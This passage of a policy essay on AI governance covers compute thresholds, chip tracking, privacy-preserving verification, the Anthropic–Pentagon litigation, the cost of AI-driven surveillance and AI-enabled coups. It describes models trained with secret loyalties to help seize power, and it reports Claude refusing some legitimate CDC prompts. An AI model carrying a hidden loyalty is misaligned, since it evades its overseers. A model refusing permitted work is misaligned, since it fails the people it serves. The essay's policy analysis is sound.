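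An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In the week of Scott's decision, Nvidia announced that foreign firms renting out its chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate the chips for US government audits. This weakens the group's claim that tracking may be infeasible, though Nvidia's own software may not stop a skilled smuggler.

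### Why thresholds keep falling

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better algorithms. At that rate, in a little over six years, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 32. Some advances are sudden. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

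A regulator who wants to prevent a particular danger, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, must keep lowering the threshold as developers need less computation to build such a model. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would have governments review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models regularly and lowering the threshold whenever one reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before.

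A regulator who wants to monitor only the leading developers has to keep raising the computation threshold, because those developers use more computation every year and smaller companies soon cross any fixed line. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold tenfold for this reason. The EU's approach can keep exempting small developers, but a policy of preventing a fixed danger would eventually have to cover them too.

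Delay makes this harder. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters will take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a training run that needs 32,000 chips now will need about 76 after five and a half years and about five after eight. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

Thresholds for training also don't cover harm from using a model. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word). A million tokens, enough for several long books, take 2 × 10^17 operations. One chip could do that in 500 seconds at the speed assumed above, or perhaps a few hours in practice. Someone who has downloaded a dangerous model could use it to plan an attack and stay below all of the proposed thresholds.

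Users can also get more out of a model by letting it work for longer. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that a small published model matched a larger OpenAI reasoning model on some tests by generating and combining many answers. It also cites research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. A regulator might correctly measure the computation used to train such a model and still underestimate what it can do.

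Monitoring chips would also have done little about the July break-in at Hugging Face, where the developer was one of the best-known companies in the world.

### Answering yes or no without opening the files

Engineers are trying to let an inspector confirm a fact about a computation without seeing the rest of it. One method is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read, then signs a statement identifying the program it ran. A developer and a government could agree on a program that tests a model for knowledge of biological weapons. The developer would load the model and the government would load its questions, both encrypted so that neither side could read the other's. The chip would decrypt them inside the sealed area, run the test and release only "pass" or "fail".

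Nvidia's recent chips have a basic form of this. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of such tests to be possible soon, but doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a foreign government that could take one apart in a laboratory.

Cryptographic proofs would reduce the need to trust the chip. The developer would publish a digital fingerprint of its model and training records, which doesn't reveal them but ensures that it can't alter them later without detection. It would then compute a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that a statement about those records is true, such as "this training run used fewer than 10^25 operations", without learning anything else about them. The inspector would still need another way to find runs the developer had never recorded.

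Cryptographic proofs work for small computations, but producing one usually takes far more computing than the work it describes. Even if it took only a thousand times as much, proving something about a run of 10^26 operations would take 32 million chips for 90 days. Ansari ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms he examines, though it is also among those a treaty would need most. He argues that hardware need not be impossible to break into if an inspector can tell afterwards that someone has done so. Nuclear inspectors use seals in much the same way.

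Even yes-or-no answers can compromise privacy. An inspector who could ask any 20 yes-or-no questions could pick out one possibility from a million, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Even answering a single question, such as "Has any user of this server asked about ricin?", can require searching every user's conversations. These techniques would protect privacy only if the law fixed the permitted questions in advance and restricted them to facts about the model or the amount of computation.

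### Ball's objection

The policy analyst Dean Ball has made the best-known civil liberties argument against monitoring inside the chip. He writes that a chip could, in principle, examine the computations running on it and detect malicious use. This would help the developers of published models, who have no other way to monitor people who download them. But in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that it would be at least a "government-mandated security vulnerability" in every advanced AI chip, and at worst a backdoor through which the government could watch all the AI computing done on those chips.

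He cites the Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the hackers do not seem to have got in through the wiretap systems. The general argument still has force, because a hidden channel into the chips of a large data centre would be worth more to a foreign spy than almost any wiretap.

Ball also expects people to avoid monitored chips. They can already run capable models on home computers, and groups have trained modest ones over the internet using chips in many places. Strict controls could create an underground market. They also give China another reason to build its own chip industry, and once it has one, American rules would have little effect there. He points out that export controls began with a narrow range of products sold to China and within about two years had grown into a plan covering large data centres around the world.

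Companies and their allies have made related complaints about the Chip Security Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the required mechanism to the Clipper Chip and says location checks would be unreliable on a large scale. The opinion article in the Washington Examiner replies that the feature is not new, because advanced chips can already prove their identity to a remote server, and that the bill would let companies choose their own methods.

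The strength of the backdoor objection depends on what the mechanism can do. A chip that answers a timing signal gives an intruder little to steal except its location. A mechanism that can switch chips off is more dangerous, because someone who took it over could disable a hospital's computers or a rival's data centre. Ball's objection is strongest against hardware that reads the computation, which would expose private conversations to whoever controlled it. The Chip Security Act, as Eastland describes it, requires nothing of that kind.

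O'Gara and colleagues accept that careless designs could help governments spy on citizens. They also see a possible gain in freedom, because a government that can verify where chips are might not need to ban their sale to whole countries. But they admit that a government would have to be extremely confident in the checks before it relaxed its controls.

### Home computers and researchers

Scher and colleagues at MIRI agree with Ball that monitoring data centres will not always be enough. If algorithms keep improving, they write, ordinary home computers will eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of those machines and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". To stop the improvement, they propose banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

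This would spare the owners of home computers by putting more pressure on a smaller group. By one estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. These people would come under surveillance because of their skills, without being suspected of a crime.

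A ban on publishing results would also face a serious challenge under the First Amendment. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An idea for a better training algorithm would be at least as hard to contain, since anyone with a few chips could test it.

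Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that the present course is far more likely to end in authoritarian rule, because a handful of people might control the first superintelligence. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear sites, and they suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

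An earlier MIRI report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), gives this answer less support than one might expect. It compares four possible futures and rates the risk that the world gets stuck with a bad regime as medium both under an international halt, which it prefers, and under continued light regulation of AI. It rates the halt much better on the risks of losing control of AI and of its misuse. The case for accepting this much monitoring therefore rests mainly on how likely one thinks those disasters are, since someone who considers them remote would be giving up a good deal of liberty for little in return.

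## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and surveillance by the state

A government that monitors AI developers may also buy their products, which it can use to watch its own citizens. Some opponents of monitoring therefore think the state may be a more dangerous user of AI than the criminals it wants to stop. A version of this dispute reached the American courts in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

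### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They barred lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision, and mass surveillance of Americans, but gave foreigners no comparable protection from surveillance.

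The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. It also could not see what officials asked Claude, so it might never have found out if the department had broken the terms.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI allows forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". He also objected on technical grounds that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that it was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill.

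Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the department must be able to use the models for every lawful purpose and that no supplier could have a veto. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who would decide whether to allow those uses if an official later wanted them.

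Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive defence contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the supply chain label implies that the product is a danger. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the department's demand.

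### The measures against the company

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade anyone who does business with the military from doing business with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

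In a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, called Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable Claude during a military operation. Hegseth signed formal determinations under two laws on 3 March. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." According to Anthropic (2026), the company did not receive one of the two determinations until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

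### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because different courts review decisions under the two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements. Michael's memorandum had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin also held that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting.

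The law in the California case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this description and that the law did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the government later relied instead on the risk that the company would deliver a sabotaged update. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she said that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

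Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The court weighed limited financial harm to one company against judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

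The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is wider. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add an unwanted function with malicious intent, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, but wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon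 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The department has a reasonable worry that software could refuse an instruction during a battle and get people killed. Claude has refused government users before. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the department tests each model before using it, and it could simply stop buying from a supplier it distrusts.

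The majority's reading would also cover every other large AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model.

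Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it may not enforce the wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the court's ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that developers could not promise safe products if the Pentagon might blacklist them for any safeguard it disliked (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic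 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government has also appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

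Neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. The answer depends on surveillance law, most of which was written when watching people was expensive.

### What it costs to watch someone

In a 2014 article for the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum, Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that secretly following a suspect by car with five officers cost about $275 an hour. A GPS tracker on the suspect's car cost about 36 cents an hour when used for four weeks. Four weeks of continuous surveillance would therefore cost roughly $185,000 with officers and $240 with the tracker. They proposed that judges should suspect a privacy violation whenever a new method costs a tenth as much as the one it replaces, because the high cost of surveillance had protected people in cases where the law did not.

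By 2022 police could follow people's movements without attaching a tracking device. That year the Associated Press reported on documents, obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, showing that a company called Fog Data Science sold police forces searchable location histories from ordinary phone apps. The company claimed to cover 250 million devices, and a subscription could cost as little as $7,500 a year. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought personal details of American military personnel from data brokers for as little as 12 cents a person.

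Somebody still had to read the material and interpret it, which limited even very determined governments. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 100,000 informants for a population of about 16 million. To match the Stasi's ratio of full-time employees to population, the United States would need about 1.9 million secret police.

AI removes much of this limit. Suppose the average American sends and receives 20,000 words a day, which is probably too high. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 80 minutes to read them, so one reader could cover six people in an eight-hour shift, and covering all 340 million Americans would take about 57 million readers. Each person's text would come to roughly 10 million tokens a year. In August 2025, OpenAI charged five cents per million tokens of input to its smallest GPT-5 model. At that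 price, reading everything would cost about 50 cents per person, or $170 million a year for the whole country, compared with the roughly $100 billion the United States spends on intelligence each year.

That figure excludes the cost of collecting the text and writing up the results. A model this cheap would also make many mistakes, although an agency could use a better one for the people it flagged. Still, the figure is a tiny fraction of the $140 per person that Bostrom assumed for his panopticon.

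The government can build a detailed profile of someone without intercepting any messages. It can buy location histories, collect public posts, and add the records it already holds on taxes, benefits, travel and car registration. Each source may be lawful and reveal little by itself, but together they can reveal who attends which church, who is ill, who is having an affair and who went to a protest. Detectives could already combine such facts about a suspect, but AI lets an agency do it for everyone and search the results.

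A 2022 report by advisers to the Director of National Intelligence, published in 2023, recognised much of this danger. It noted that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that phones and the trade in data had produced the same effect. *Chatrie* concerned records that a court had ordered Google to hand over, so agencies can argue that buying similar records is not a search. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

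False positives also matter less to a repressive government than to a detective. If software wrongly marked one American in a thousand as disloyal, the list of 340,000 people would be nearly useless for preventing an attack, but it might be good enough for a ruler who wants to frighten people.

### How governments already use AI

China's campaign in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live, is the best-documented case of software flagging people as suspicious on a large scale. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits. Human Rights Watch found that the system flagged ordinary behaviour, such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door, as suspicious. According to a leaked bulletin published in 2019 by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform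 listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention.

OpenAI's threat reports contain more recent examples. In February 2025 the company said it had banned users who asked ChatGPT to help debug and advertise a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services live reports about protests in Western countries. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a user whose account was apparently linked to a Chinese government body had wanted help planning a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records.

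These reports are good evidence of what some officials or their contractors wanted, but weaker evidence of what anyone built. OpenAI could not confirm that the Uyghur system ever operated. The protest monitor appeared to run mainly on other models, including a version of Meta's Llama, which is published, so no company could ban the monitor's users from it. OpenAI detected the users in these reports by examining their conversations, but Anthropic cannot examine the Pentagon's conversations.

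Democracies use similar technology with more restraint. London's Metropolitan Police scan faces in the street and compare them with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025 they scanned more than three million faces, which led to 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. They counted ten of the alerts as false. The error rate is low partly because the software looks for particular people and does not try to guess who is dangerous. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people, though ten cases are too few to measure bias. The police also briefly recorded the faces of millions of innocent people to make the 962 arrests.

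The American government has gone further with immigrants. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave the data company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system to help choose whom to deport and track who had left. In March Axios had reported that the State Department was using AI to review foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas. In September a federal judge ruled that the administration's wider policy of targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. The courts provided a check that people in Xinjiang did not have, but some of the students had spent weeks in detention before the ruling.

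### Seizing power with fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine an extreme form of the worry about state power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They argue that anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed many other people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and enough of the public. These people can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, they failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

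AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials would make such refusals much less important. The report describes three ways this might happen:

- A head of state could replace staff with AI systems openly designed to obey him.
- Someone with access to the training process could give a model a secret loyalty, which would survive as the army and the civil service adopted it.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military networks.

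The report's suspects include the leaders of AI companies as well as presidents and generals.

No current AI system could replace an army, and a would-be dictator would need large numbers of armed robots or some other way to control the streets. The danger therefore depends on capabilities that may be years away, and on governments deploying them without adequate checks. Surveillance is a likelier early step because AI already reads and sorts text well. It would help a ruler find opponents before they could organise, and it would be harder to expose. The public learned about the NSA's phone-records programme because Edward Snowden, one contractor among thousands of insiders, objected. A programme run by a few officials and a large AI model would have far fewer insiders who might do the same.

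Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that independent experts check AI systems for secret loyalties and that several institutions have access to the most capable systems. They also recommend training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, even when the user is a senior official. The D.C. Circuit's decision makes such training harder. If training a model to refuse counts as "manipulation" regardless of motive, a developer that taught a military system to reject illegal orders might risk being blacklisted as Anthropic was. The department could ask for this training, but a president planning to break the law would be unlikely to request it.

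### Why an elected government might object

Many people who dislike mass surveillance would still not want Anthropic to decide what the army may do, because voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president. A company also knows little about the operations it is judging, and each supplier might impose different moral rules. Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on. Michael said that Anthropic had once proposed that officials call it in real time to request an exception, which would be alarming in a war.

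Amodei accepted part of this before the deadline, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. These offers weaken the claim that Anthropic sought a veto, because restricting the use of its own product did not stop the department from buying elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

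Microsoft made a similar choice in September 2025, when it cut off some of its services to an Israeli intelligence unit. *The Guardian* and its partners had reported that the unit stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said that it did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The unit had reportedly begun moving the recordings before it lost the services.

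These refusals are therefore weak protection unless most suppliers make them. Elected legislators should set the limits, but Congress has not yet decided how far agencies may use AI to profile Americans from purchased data. Until it does, accepting "all lawful uses" leaves that choice mainly to the officials who want to profile people. A supplier's contract can at least make them find another supplier, and a public argument may prompt Congress to act. The government's power to punish a company for starting that argument is more worrying than its power to buy a different model.

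### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists its other leaders as Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

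The Super Intelligence Force is a task force of officials, not a police unit. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. Counting from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. The task force will also study how people report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing legal powers.

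None of these accounts describes the task force as having any power to search, arrest or demand documents. A president cannot create such powers by announcing a task force, any more than Halifax could create them by signing a warrant. But its members already have considerable powers in their own jobs. Ferguson's commission is investigating several AI companies, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and helps set the yearly rules for Section 702 surveillance. A company that angered one member might reasonably fear scrutiny from another.

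Clayton's role also blurs the line between intelligence and policing. The 1947 law that created the CIA denied it police powers and any role in internal security, because Congress did not want a secret police force. Clayton does not run the CIA day to day, and coordinating policy is not policing. But if the task force recommends a central office to receive reports about dangerous AI users, putting it under the intelligence director would regularly supply intelligence agencies with information about Americans. Putting it in a civilian agency with its own inspector general would be safer.

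The task force itself is subject to little oversight. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Congress can question Clayton and Ferguson about their agencies, and courts can review what those agencies do to a particular company or person. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which exposed the failure of the phone-records programme, would be a natural choice to examine any new monitoring, but Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum. The public may not get to see the task force's papers either. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that a task force of senior officials under President Reagan was not an "agency" covered by the Freedom of Information Act. Journalists could still request copies held by the members' agencies, although intelligence agencies can withhold much of what they hold.
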